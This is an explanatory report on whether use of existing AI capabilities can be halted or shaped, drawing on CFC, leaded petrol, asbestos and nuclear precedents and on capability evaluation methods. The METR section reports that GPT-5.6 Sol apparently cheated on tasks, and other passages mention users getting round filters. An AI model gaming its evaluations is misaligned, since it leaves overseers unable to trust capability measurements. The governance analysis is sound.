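# Can the deployment of existing AI capabilities be stopped or slowed?

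## What does it mean to stop, delay or shape the use of a capability that already exists?

A capability is something an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do, such as translate a contract, imitate a voice or find a security hole in a program. This section concerns capabilities that already work well enough to be useful, whereas much of the public argument about AI concerns capabilities that no system has yet. When people are using a capability or are about to, a government, a company or a school may want to stop that use, delay it, or allow it only under conditions. Whether they succeed depends a good deal on who has copies of the system, who else has a similar one, and how much work already relies on it.

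One existing AI capability is finding software vulnerabilities, which are mistakes in a program that let an outsider break in. Defenders who find a vulnerability first can repair it before attackers exploit it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which an AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision) identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. More than 100 experts wrote the report, using evidence from before December 2025. It also says that criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations, and that it remains uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

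### From a file of numbers to a tool in use

The core of such a system is a model, a computer program that turns an input, such as source code, into an output, such as a list of suspected flaws. Developers train the model rather than writing its rules by hand. In training, they run huge quantities of text and code through it and adjust the strengths of its internal connections, over weeks or months, until the outputs improve. Those strengths, stored as numbers, are the model's weights. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but the end product is a file, and anyone who has the file and suitable computers can run the model, a process called inference.

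Developers turn a model into a product by adding an interface, filters that block some requests, and tools that let the model open files or execute code. Bengio and colleagues call the model and these additions together a "system", so GPT-5 is a model and ChatGPT is a system. A provider can restrict a system by removing a tool or adding a filter, without changing the model's weights.

Models also differ in how people get access to them. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and users send requests to it through an app or a programming interface. The provider can monitor those requests, quickly change the filters or switch the service off. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download. Bengio and colleagues list several intermediate arrangements, including one in which customers may fine-tune a hosted model, training it a little further for their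 own purposes. The download matters most to anyone who may later want to restrict the model, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

Deployment means making a system available for real use, whether or not the public has access. The developer of a tool that finds flaws in code might license it to a few banks, or secretly run it on the company's own code. The second is called internal deployment. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis since updated, notes that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appear to have been used inside the companies before release. It singles out one internal use as potentially concerning, which is using the most capable models to design, train or improve their successors.

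Diffusion is the spread of a capability to more developers and holders, as when a second company trains a model that finds software flaws about as well as the first company's. Adoption is when people start using an available capability, as when software firms run such a model on their own code. Either can happen without much of the other. For example, five laboratories may have a capability that hardly anyone uses, and thousands of businesses may use a tool that only one company can supply.

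### Three outcomes and five targets

Stopping the use of a capability means ending it. Delaying it means postponing it, perhaps until testers have finished their work or defenders have fixed the worst flaws. Shaping it means allowing it to continue under conditions on who may use the system, for what purposes and how.

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists what the provider of a hosted model can do after release. The provider can block particular users or admit only approved ones. It can cap the number of requests per hour, filter the outputs, reduce how much text the model can take in at once, or forbid high-stakes applications. The most drastic measures are to pull the model from the market, cut the power to the machines or destroy the model. Most of the listed measures shape how the model is used. Another, a moratorium on redeployment until an independent review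 approves it, starts as a halt and becomes a delay if the review approves redeployment. Providers can also combine measures. For example, the owner of a flaw finder could give verified security teams full access and everyone else a filtered version.

Shaping how a capability is used is appealing when the capability is general. The Centre for Future Generations, in *AI governance challenges part 2*, points out that the danger of a general ability such as understanding text depends on what people do with it, so developers add filters and standing instructions to the trained model. Determined users can sometimes get round both. Removing the ability from the model is difficult. O'Brien and colleagues list removing dangerous capabilities as an option, but caution that one common technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback (further training guided by people's ratings), steers a model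 away from dangerous outputs without deleting the underlying ability.

Each of these outcomes also needs a target, and there are at least five. The table shows what a halt would mean for each target, using flaw-finding as the example.

| Target | What a halt would involve | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| One feature | The provider removes the tool that scans a whole program automatically | Users paste in the code piece by piece and question the same model |
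| One model | The provider withdraws the model | The provider's other models, which may find many of the same flaws |
| One provider | A government orders the company to end its service | Rival companies' models and open-weight models |
| One kind of use | A law forbids scanning other people's systems without permission | Permitted scanning, and illegal scanning that nobody detects |
| The capability wherever it turns up | Every holder stops, including developers with internal models and people with downloaded copies | Flaw-finding by human experts and by older tools |

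The 2026 suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 affected a single model. Whether such a step works depends on its aim. If a company only wants to avoid helping attackers find security flaws, withdrawing its own model is enough. If the aim is to keep attackers from having that capability at all, withdrawal may do very little, because something similar is probably available elsewhere. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) estimates that advanced open-weight models lag the leading proprietary ones by only several months, and Bengio and colleagues put the lag at less than a year. The second estimate is based on general benchmark scores, so the ability to find flaws could spread faster or slower.

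The targets can also interfere with one another. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a company whose hosted model is under attack by people using a rival's leaked model. The company considers shaping the use of its model by keeping the service open only to trusted customers. But the attackers could use the leaked model, which the company can't control, to hack into those customers' accounts, so the company stops access for everyone.

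A developer's internal use of a capability is easy to overlook. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the governance of internal deployment, finds that many existing and proposed rules use separate terms for release to outsiders (for example, "placing on the market") and a company's own use ("putting into use"). Other rules define deployment broadly enough to cover both. A ban that covered only release to outsiders could end all sales of a flaw-finding tool while the developer's staff kept using it.

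### Why a training pause is a different measure

Most proposals to regulate advanced AI focus on the hardware for training powerful models, according to AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, an essay on technologies that ordinary regulation has held back. A pause in training prevents the creation of new, stronger weights but doesn't affect existing ones, so a tool that finds software flaws would still work after the pause began. Supporters of a pause often present this as an advantage. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues for a ban on advanced AI research and development but says that people could keep ChatGPT and continue working out how to use the tools they have.

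In practice the line is less clear, because a model can become more capable after release even if its weights don't change. O'Brien and colleagues list several ways users and researchers can get more out of a released model, including connecting it to outside tools, building agent software around it and automating the search for better prompts. Bengio and colleagues find that recent improvements have come increasingly from post-training (refinement after the main training run) and from extra computing power at the time of use, which lets a model work on a problem for longer. So a model that finds software flaws might find more of them next year with exactly the same weights, because somebody gave it a debugger and an extra hour. Raising a usage limit can have a similar effect. In another of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, a provider allows more requests per hour, and agent software that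 used to stall a few minutes into each hour becomes practical, both for legitimate start-ups and for a destabilisation campaign against a small country.

Enforcing a pause on training could also restrict deployment, because training and inference both need computing hardware. The companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* accepts that the services which could continue under a ban would depend on how well inspectors could verify that nobody was using the chips to develop stronger AI. If verification were poor, a training pause would stop some existing services too. A deployment halt would still allow training. The developer could withdraw its flaw finder from every customer and train the next one, with the withdrawn model's help if the halt did not cover internal use.

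### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) gives the standard account of why it is difficult to restrict a technology already in use. Early in a technology's life, society could still change it easily but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, change has become slow and expensive. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes the book on the early stage: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." In between, other technologies and habits grow up around the first one until changing it means changing them as well, a process Collingridge calls entrenchment.

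In *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, Liebert and Schmidt (2010) break the argument into three assumptions, about time, knowledge and who has the power to act. They also observe that Collingridge is not very specific about when "early" ends and "late" begins. That vagueness is a problem for AI because users can come to depend on a tool before anyone has worked out its effects, in which case both halves of the dilemma apply at the same time. People may know that a model can find flaws without knowing what will follow once thousands of people have it. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers were already using AI while the balance between attack and defence was still unclear. They also describe a related "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who risk making useless or harmful rules if they act early and risk leaving societies unprotected if they wait for proof.

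Collingridge did not conclude that control is hopeless. The best-known part of the remedy is to prefer decisions that people can correct afterwards, a property that Collingridge called corrigibility. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, find that later writers on responsible innovation have taken up this idea but undervalue other advice in the same work:

- Keep other options alive, so that nobody depends on a single technology.
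- Look at the "control cost", meaning the cost of applying a remedy if the decision proves mistaken. Where nobody knows that cost in advance, choose the option with low fixed costs, since less money is lost if it fails.
- Favour technologies that are insensitive to error, where people discover a mistake quickly and it makes little difference to the final result.
- Be wary of long lead times, very large units, heavy capital investment and specialised infrastructure.

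For the flaw finder, this favours a hosted release to a limited number of customers over publishing the weights, because the provider can reverse only the hosted release. It also favours customers who keep another way of checking their code. O'Brien and colleagues recommend something close to this, apparently without having Collingridge in mind. They say that, before anything goes wrong, developers should reserve the right in their contracts to restrict a model and should arrange fallbacks for customers.

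The remedy has drawbacks. Small, flexible units give up economies of scale. Liebert and Schmidt suspect that applying the criteria strictly could stop the development of new technologies altogether. Collingridge recognised that competition also works against the remedy, because rivals concentrate on improving the same line of technology and stop exploring alternatives. Genus and Stirling add that he never explained how to decide who counts as affected by a technology, or how those people could get real influence over it.

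### Two opposed starting points

*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) is one of the strongest statements of the view that if a technology offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages, efforts to prevent its development will fail and barriers will only postpone it. The three write for Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, so they have a stake in the answer. They argue that inventions depend on earlier inventions, and that once the prerequisites exist, the next step follows quickly and often in several places at once. In 1886, for example, two people independently discovered the modern process for smelting aluminium, one in the United States and one in France. The paper argues that because nobody designed the course of technology, nobody can redirect it for long. It treats nuclear power as a weak counterexample,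 since coal, oil and gas could do the same job at a similar price.

The opposite view is that societies can restrain or steer technology. The companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* cites the regulation of uranium enrichment, new drugs, housing, and hairdressers, who must pass a licensing exam in every American state. It says that many of these areas are regulated too much, but takes the record as proof that societies can regulate technology. *Paths Untaken* (Maas, 2022) argues that people underestimate how often technology is restrained, because failures of arms control are memorable while weapons that were never built get little attention. *Technocalvinism* (Drago, 2025), a direct reply to the Mechanize essay, rejects total technological determinism and holds that societies can steer which technologies come first.

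Most of this dispute is about whether people will develop a technology at all. The two sides disagree less than it seems about restraining the use of one that already exists. Barnett and colleagues allow that delaying a technology or regulating its use may be possible. AI Impacts, on the other side, considers it much easier to prevent an innovation than to prevent its spread, since imitators have a design to copy and can see the benefits, and it acknowledges that AI systems spread easily because they are software. Maas concedes that AI mostly lacks the features that helped restraint in the past, including a long development path with no profitable stages, a single institution in charge, and public aversion.

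Barnett and colleagues' point about nuclear power needs care when applied to AI, because substitutes can either make a capability easier to give up or keep it available. If companies could find nearly as many flaws with human experts and older tools, a society could give up AI flaw-finding and lose little, much as it could generate power from gas instead of uranium. But if the nearest substitute for one AI model is another AI model, withdrawing the first has little effect on its users or on the capability's availability.

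## Have societies stopped other technologies after they came into use?

Societies have withdrawn technologies that millions of people relied on, but withdrawal usually took decades and seldom happened in every country at once. By 2010 the world had cut production of ozone-destroying chemicals by 98%. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, ran out of it in 2021. People still mine and buy asbestos, which causes cancer.

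Writers on technological restraint often rely instead on technologies that never came into wide use. Researchers have cloned mammals since Dolly the sheep in 1996, but many countries forbid cloning people, and nobody has credibly shown that a cloned baby exists. Large-scale geoengineering, such as spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet, has also remained mostly a proposal. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that geoengineering could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year at about a thousandth of that in costs, and says that climate scientists and activists have effectively prevented even the research. But opponents of human cloning and geoengineering never had to take a product away from customers or from companies that depended on selling it. AI tools in daily use have both, so technologies that were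 withdrawn after they came into use are a better guide.

### CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) don't burn and are barely toxic, so manufacturers used them to cool refrigerators, propel aerosol sprays, blow foam and clean circuit boards. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. The chlorine acts as a catalyst, so one atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules.

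Companies stopped using CFCs in aerosols first, because pumps and other propellants could replace them. The consumer products company SC Johnson announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, and the United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978. Other uses were harder to replace. The chemical company DuPont had nearly a quarter of the world's CFC production capacity, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997). DuPont warned that businesses connected with CFCs contributed $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed 200,000 people. It looked for substitutes in the late 1970s, but those it found were too toxic or too expensive, and customers had no reason to pay more while CFCs were legal. When political pressure eased in the early 1980s, DuPont stopped funding the search.

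In 1985 British scientists discovered the ozone hole over Antarctica. The following year, while researchers were still arguing about its cause, DuPont endorsed international limits on CFCs. Maxwell and Briscoe attribute the company's change of position partly to the science and the threat of American regulation, and partly to money. CFCs had become a poor business because the ban on their use in aerosols had left producers with too much capacity. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and it was better placed than most rivals to make them. Buyers of refrigerators would hardly notice, because the coolant was a small part of the price. But nobody would buy the substitutes unless governments restricted CFCs.

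The Montreal Protocol, which twenty-four countries signed in 1987, initially required only a 50% cut in CFC production. Amendments in 1990 and 1992 turned this into a phase-out by 1996 in developed countries and by 2010 in developing ones, according to the American agency NOAA. A fund paid for conversions in poorer countries, supporting 6,875 projects and activities by the end of 2010. Annual production of all the controlled substances, weighted by the damage they do to ozone, fell from more than 1.8 million tonnes in 1987 to about 45,000 in 2010, according to the UN Environment Programme's *Achievements in Stratospheric Ozone Protection* (2012).

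The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals worked, although few good substitutes were on sale when countries signed it in 1987. Half a year later, in March 1988, a *Fortune* article (CNN Money, 1988) reported that nearly all the few substitutes on sale were inferior, more expensive or more dangerous. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005) describes how thirteen producers, later seventeen, then pooled their safety testing while competing fiercely to get new chemicals to market. In 1988 observers didn't expect commercial production of one important refrigerant before 1993, but a year later DuPont said it would start by the end of 1990. A ban can therefore come before the substitute, provided that some capable firm expects to profit from supplying one.

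Some producers violated the treaty. Emissions of CFC-11, a common ingredient of insulating foam, rose after 2012 although the treaty had banned production from 2010. Scientists noticed the rise in air samples from remote stations and published it in 2018, about five years after the cheating began. Caixin's *China Continues to Dispute Mounting CFC Pollution Evidence* (2019) reported that a later study attributed 40% to 60% of the increase to eastern China, and that China's environment ministry questioned the research. Chinese inspectors found only small amounts of illegal production, but enforcement increased, and in 2019 global emissions dropped by about a quarter, to roughly their level before the rise.

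The withdrawal is still not quite complete. The Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, says the phase-out is 99.5% complete, but in November 2026 the parties failed to agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations or on measures against illegal trade. Old foam and cooling equipment still leak CFCs. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports research suggesting that emissions from ozone-depleting chemicals used as industrial raw materials, together with space debris, could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade. Weather made the 2026 ozone hole the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, though NOAA (2026) says it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the chemicals had been as abundant as they were in 2000.

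### Leaded petrol

Chemists at General Motors found in 1921 that a little tetraethyl lead made engines run better, and by the 1970s almost all petrol contained it, according to Chemistry World. After five workers died in 1924 at a New Jersey plant making the additive, some local authorities banned leaded petrol, and the manufacturer suspended sales in 1925. A government committee then found no good grounds for prohibition, and sales resumed the next year. Withdrawal would have cost little at that point, and people already knew that lead was poisonous, but nobody could yet show how the small amounts in exhaust fumes affected the public.

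West Germany passed a law restricting lead in petrol in 1971, and the United States issued its first federal rules in 1973. A separate campaign against smog also helped. American carmakers were starting to fit catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases but are ruined by lead, so new cars needed unleaded petrol anyway. Blood tests then showed the benefit directly, as lead levels in Americans' blood fell along with lead in petrol. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996.

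Much of the world was slower to stop using leaded gasoline. From 2002 a UN-backed partnership of 73 governments, industry groups and others campaigned against it country by country (Lobet, 2021). Most of Africa had stopped by 2006 and most of Asia and the Pacific by 2007, according to Fuels & Lubes' *UNEP partnership announces end of lead use in gasoline*. North Korea, Myanmar and Afghanistan continued until about 2016. A few other countries stopped later, and Algeria was the last. The phase-out took about 50 years from the first national limits. The UN estimates the gains at more than 1.2 million premature deaths prevented and $2.44 trillion a year saved (Michigan Public, 2021).

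Lobet points out that people had known about the danger of lead for more than a century before countries stopped using leaded petrol in cars. The change was slow partly because refineries had to pay for new equipment while the benefits went to everyone who breathed the air. The remaining supplier also had a reason to resist it. In 2010 Innospec, by then the main maker of the lead additive, pleaded guilty to bribing officials in Iraq and Indonesia to protect its sales. Sellers could not easily hide leaded petrol from regulators, though, because a laboratory can test a sample from any pump. The campaign against leaded petrol covered only road fuel, and small piston-engined aircraft still use leaded fuel.

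### Asbestos

More than 60 countries have banned asbestos, a mineral with strong, heat-resistant fibres that builders put in roofing, insulation and pipes, and carmakers put in brakes. The withdrawal succeeded in much of the rich world but failed elsewhere. World production peaked in 1977 at nearly 5 million tonnes a year, with mines in about 25 countries. It is still well over a million tonnes, most of it from Russia, Kazakhstan, China and Brazil, and India is a major buyer.

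The harm from asbestos was hard to see because the cancers that inhaled fibres can cause often appear 20 to 50 years later, when a worker may have retired and the employer may no longer exist. Britain regulated dust in asbestos factories in 1931 but didn't ban the last common type, white asbestos, until 1999. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency ordered a phase-out in 1989, and a federal court overturned most of it two years later. American demand collapsed anyway, largely because lawsuits by sick workers made asbestos financially ruinous to sell. The agency banned the remaining uses of white asbestos in 2024.

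Substitutes such as cellulose, glass and plastic fibres exist for most uses of asbestos, but they often cost more, which matters a lot to people buying cheap roofing. Asbestos had no dominant producer that expected to earn more from the replacement, as DuPont did with CFCs. Countries that mine asbestos mainly stood to lose from a switch, and a few have repeatedly blocked proposals to add white asbestos to an international list of hazardous materials whose export requires the importing country's consent. Bans are also laborious to enforce, because somebody has to suspect a product before a laboratory can test it for the fibres. Australia banned asbestos at the end of 2003 and has since found it in imported cars and building panels.

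### Nuclear power

Societies have slowed the use of nuclear power, and some countries have abandoned it. Its share of the world's electricity fell from more than 17% in the mid-1990s to about 9% today. Italians voted against it in a 1987 referendum, after the Chernobyl disaster, and Italy closed its plants. Germany decided to phase it out after the 2011 Fukushima accident and shut its last reactors in 2023. Japan took all its reactors offline after the accident but has since restarted some, so restraint can also be reversed.

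Nuclear power was about as easy to control as a technology gets. Few organisations can build a reactor, and reactors are hard to hide. Coal, gas and imported electricity could replace nuclear power, though coal causes many more deaths through air pollution. The harm was visible in rare, widely remembered accidents. AI Impacts estimates that safety oversight made American plants ten times as expensive to build. It also describes a feedback loop in which building fewer plants meant less practice, which kept costs high and reduced demand further. If AI followed the same pattern, limits on use could slow later development too. AI Impacts is very unsure how far this applies, because a developer may be able to improve a model with little outside deployment.

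| Technology | Producers | Substitute | How visible the harm was | Whether cheating could be detected | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | A small group of chemical firms | Ready for aerosols, developed after the treaty for many other uses | Hidden until the ozone hole of 1985 | Yes, from air samples, with some delay | 9 years from the treaty in developed countries, 23 in developing ones |
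| Leaded petrol | A few makers of the additive, many refineries | Unleaded petrol, once refineries had new equipment | Gradual, then plain from blood tests | Yes, from a fuel sample | About 50 years from the first national limits |
| Asbestos | Mines in about 25 countries at the peak | Available for most uses, often at a higher price | Delayed by decades | Yes, but one product at a time | More than 50 years since the first bans on particular uses, and unfinished |
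| Nuclear power | Few builders, large sites | Coal, gas, imports, later wind and solar | Rare but dramatic accidents | Yes, easily | From a few years to decades, only in some countries |

### Was it restraint or poor economics?

Two collections of cases are meant to show that societies hold back valuable technologies more often than people think. Matthijs Maas's essay on Verfassungsblog includes weather warfare from the Vietnam era, a scheme to put half a billion copper needles in orbit for radio communication, and the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states pursued or considered, most of which they gave up. Only a few of the cases involve a technology already in common use. One is the electric car, which had a large share of the American market in the 1900s and then lost it to petrol cars. Another is firearms in Japan, which the Tokugawa shogunate restricted for about 250 years,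 although historians dispute how strict the policy was.

Many of these technologies may have been abandoned because they were bad investments. Maas attributes the decline of the electric car to buyers who considered petrol cars more masculine and wanted to go touring, but poor batteries are a simpler explanation. Maas accepts that cost, redundancy or doubts about feasibility explain some cases, but sees genuine concern about risks, treaty commitments or public pressure in a few others. Maas adds that once a state has abandoned a technology, people tend to assume in hindsight that it was never viable. That is a fair point, but it doesn't establish that any particular case was restraint. CFCs are better evidence of restraint because they were cheap, they worked, and customers were still buying them when governments intervened.

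The AI Impacts project on "resisted technological temptations" looks for cases where the incentive to pursue a technology was large but concern about harm to others outweighed it. The three it has investigated are geoengineering, nuclear power, and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. CFCs may be the closest match for a technology already in use, but AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists them only as a plausible case that the project has not investigated.

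AI Impacts concludes that social norms strongly affect whether anyone pursues a technology, especially when regulation backs them up. A drug company that infected volunteers in defiance of medical ethics would risk not only a fine but also its standing with doctors and perhaps its business. Regulators also get blamed for approving something that goes wrong and get little credit for approving something useful, so they lean towards refusal. But norms differ between countries, as nuclear power in France and Italy shows, and they can change quickly. After one prominent editor broke the taboo on geoengineering in 2006, the number of papers on it grew more than twentyfold in two years.

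AI Impacts acknowledges the main weakness in its argument. Society might have gained trillions from these technologies, but it is unclear how much any single company or government could have kept, so perhaps none was very tempted to pursue them. Norms did matter for CFCs, as American consumers turned away from aerosol sprays before the law required it. For refrigerators, though, change came through regulation and the prospect of selling substitutes.

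Both collections also select cases in which restraint occurred, so they can show that restraint is possible but not how often attempts succeed. A fair count would include failures, and some of the best-known failures involve software. American courts forced the music-sharing service Napster to shut down in 2001, and its users moved to similar programs. The American government restricted exports of strong encryption in the 1990s, but the encryption program PGP spread abroad anyway, and in 2000 the government relaxed most of the rules.

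### How AI compares

The small number of producers is what would most help a government stop AI deployment, at least for the most capable hosted models, which come from a handful of companies. A government could deal with those companies much as governments dealt with the makers of CFCs. Open-weight models are different because anyone who has downloaded one can copy it for others, while the owner of a refrigerator couldn't make more of the CFCs inside it.

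This difference in copying matters because a model's weights don't run out. Refrigerators leak and petrol burns, so users of CFCs and lead needed new supplies, and closing a few factories eventually ended most of the use. Copying is also easier than inventing, as AI Impacts accepts, and software is cheaper to copy than anything in the table. But a ban can work even when a technology can be copied. Chemical firms already knew how to make CFCs, and some evidently did so illegally, but most customers had moved to something else and didn't come back. Running a large model also takes expensive computers. A hosted service is more like a factory product than a file because it needs those computers every day.

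AI most clearly fails the condition of having a good substitute. Refrigerators with new coolants kept food just as cold, and cars ran on unleaded petrol. Someone who loses access to a flaw-finding model can hire human experts, who are slower and more expensive, or switch to another model with the same dangers. A version that did the permitted work almost as well and was much harder to misuse would be a closer equivalent to the new coolants. Companies good at building such versions might then support restrictions on other models, as DuPont did with coolants, and for similarly mixed motives.

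Some harms from AI are easier to see than others. A victim of a faked intimate video knows what happened, while a hacked company may never learn whether the attackers used AI. No AI harm so far has had quite the effect of the ozone hole, which gave the public a single image they could grasp before scientists had settled the details. AI Impacts observes that accidents have shaped opinion on nuclear power for decades but that the public's reaction is hard to predict or steer, so a serious AI incident might lead to a ban on the wrong thing.

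Continued use of a banned AI model would also be hard to detect. A provider can see how customers use its hosted model, but a copy running on a private server leaves no trace in the air that outsiders could measure, as CFC-11 does. AI Impacts points out that a data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine. Even where detection worked, past withdrawals were slow compared with the pace of AI development. Developed countries took nine years from the treaty to phase out CFCs, while open-weight models trail the leading proprietary ones by less than a year.

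## How do analysts judge what existing AI systems can do, including unreleased ones?

Nobody can yet read a model's abilities off its weights. Analysts find out what a model can do by giving it work and checking the results, so their findings depend on the work they choose, the tools they allow and how long they let the model run. Governments and companies that want to restrict a capability need such tests to decide which systems have it. (Surveys and usage data measure something else, namely how many people use a system.)

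### Benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a marking scheme. The tester connects the model to a harness, software that presents each task, carries out the model's actions and stores its notes. The score is the share of tasks the model gets right.

In six months, AI models went from failing almost all of ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, to nearly solving it. Players get no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve every game, but the leading models scored under 1% when the foundation launched the benchmark in March 2026. By early September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness and 99.9% on an adapted one, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100% in November, but only with the adapted harness (Faisal, *ARC Prize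 2026*, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) gives the score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Leading models at launch | Under 1% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | – |

The two harnesses differ mainly in memory. On the standard one, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The adapted one preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. OpenAI had found in July that these two settings tripled the score of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). With the settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official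 leaderboard had got past the first. The amount of thinking also affects the score. On the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% at medium effort and 62.7% at maximum effort, and the maximum run cost less because the model needed fewer moves.

The standard harness is useful for comparing companies, since it tests their models in the same way. The adapted score is a better guide to what users can get a model to do, because they can switch on the same settings. The choice of harness could also matter legally, since a rule that applied to any model scoring above 80% on ARC-AGI-3 would have covered GPT-6 Astra on one harness but not the other.

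A perfect score may also mean only that the test has become too easy. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, but 39% on a version in which OpenAI used vulnerabilities from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Perhaps the older flaws were in the model's training data, or perhaps the newer ones are harder. Automatic marking also introduces errors. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that human maintainers rejected half of the code changes that passed a well-known programming benchmark, either for poor quality or for breaking the project's conventions.

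### Time horizons

METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, expresses ability as the length of task a model can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method:

1. METR pays experienced professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can. The geometric mean of the successful times becomes the length of the task. Where nobody has a reliable time, METR uses an estimate.
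2. An AI agent attempts each task six times. Software marks the answers, and reviewers look for cheating.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.
4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon. METR also reports an 80% horizon.

The curve has the form p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon (the value of t at which p is one half), and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon describes the difficulty of the work, not how long the agent can run by itself. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

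GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. OpenAI's o3 reached about two hours in 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in early 2026. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview later reached at least 16 hours, with a margin of error from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, so METR warns that measurements above that length are unreliable. In June 2026, METR could not give a robust figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, apparently because the model cheated.

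METR responded with longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Models kept improving exponentially on work that software can check but were weaker on work that needed judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task. Models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

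The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. METR (2026) put the doubling time at about seven months for 2019 to 2025, and Newsroom America gives four months. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a plausible systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times longer or shorter. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Equal proportional increases in the horizon also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

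METR's original tasks are also tidier than most jobs. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and a definite right answer, and the people METR timed knew no more about the project than a new hire would. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model in the original 2025 study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. Those models are now old, but the November results suggest some of the gap remains.

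### Combined indices

A single benchmark stops being informative once the best models all score near 100%. The research group Epoch AI addresses this by combining 41 benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Few models have taken every test, so Epoch uses the models that have taken several to compare how hard the tests are. A model's position on the index depends on both its scores and the difficulty of the tests it took. For example, if model A scores 90% on an easy test and 30% on a hard one, and model B scores 60% on the hard test without taking the easy one, the index can place B above A and predict that B would do very well on the easy test.

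An index value has no meaning by itself, unlike an hour or a percentage, so Epoch publishes a curve for each benchmark that converts the value into an expected score. For anyone considering a restriction, the index's main weakness is that it averages over abilities. A model that is mediocre at most things but excellent at finding software flaws could have a modest overall value, so two models with the same value might need quite different rules.

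Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest values on the index in November 2026. Epoch also gave these two and four other models real tasks from its staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### Hands-on tests by official bodies

Some governments run their own tests, often before a model's release. The UK's AI Security Institute builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. A benchmark might check whether a model can exploit one flaw, but on a range the model has to find a way in, work out what it has reached, and get from there to the target.

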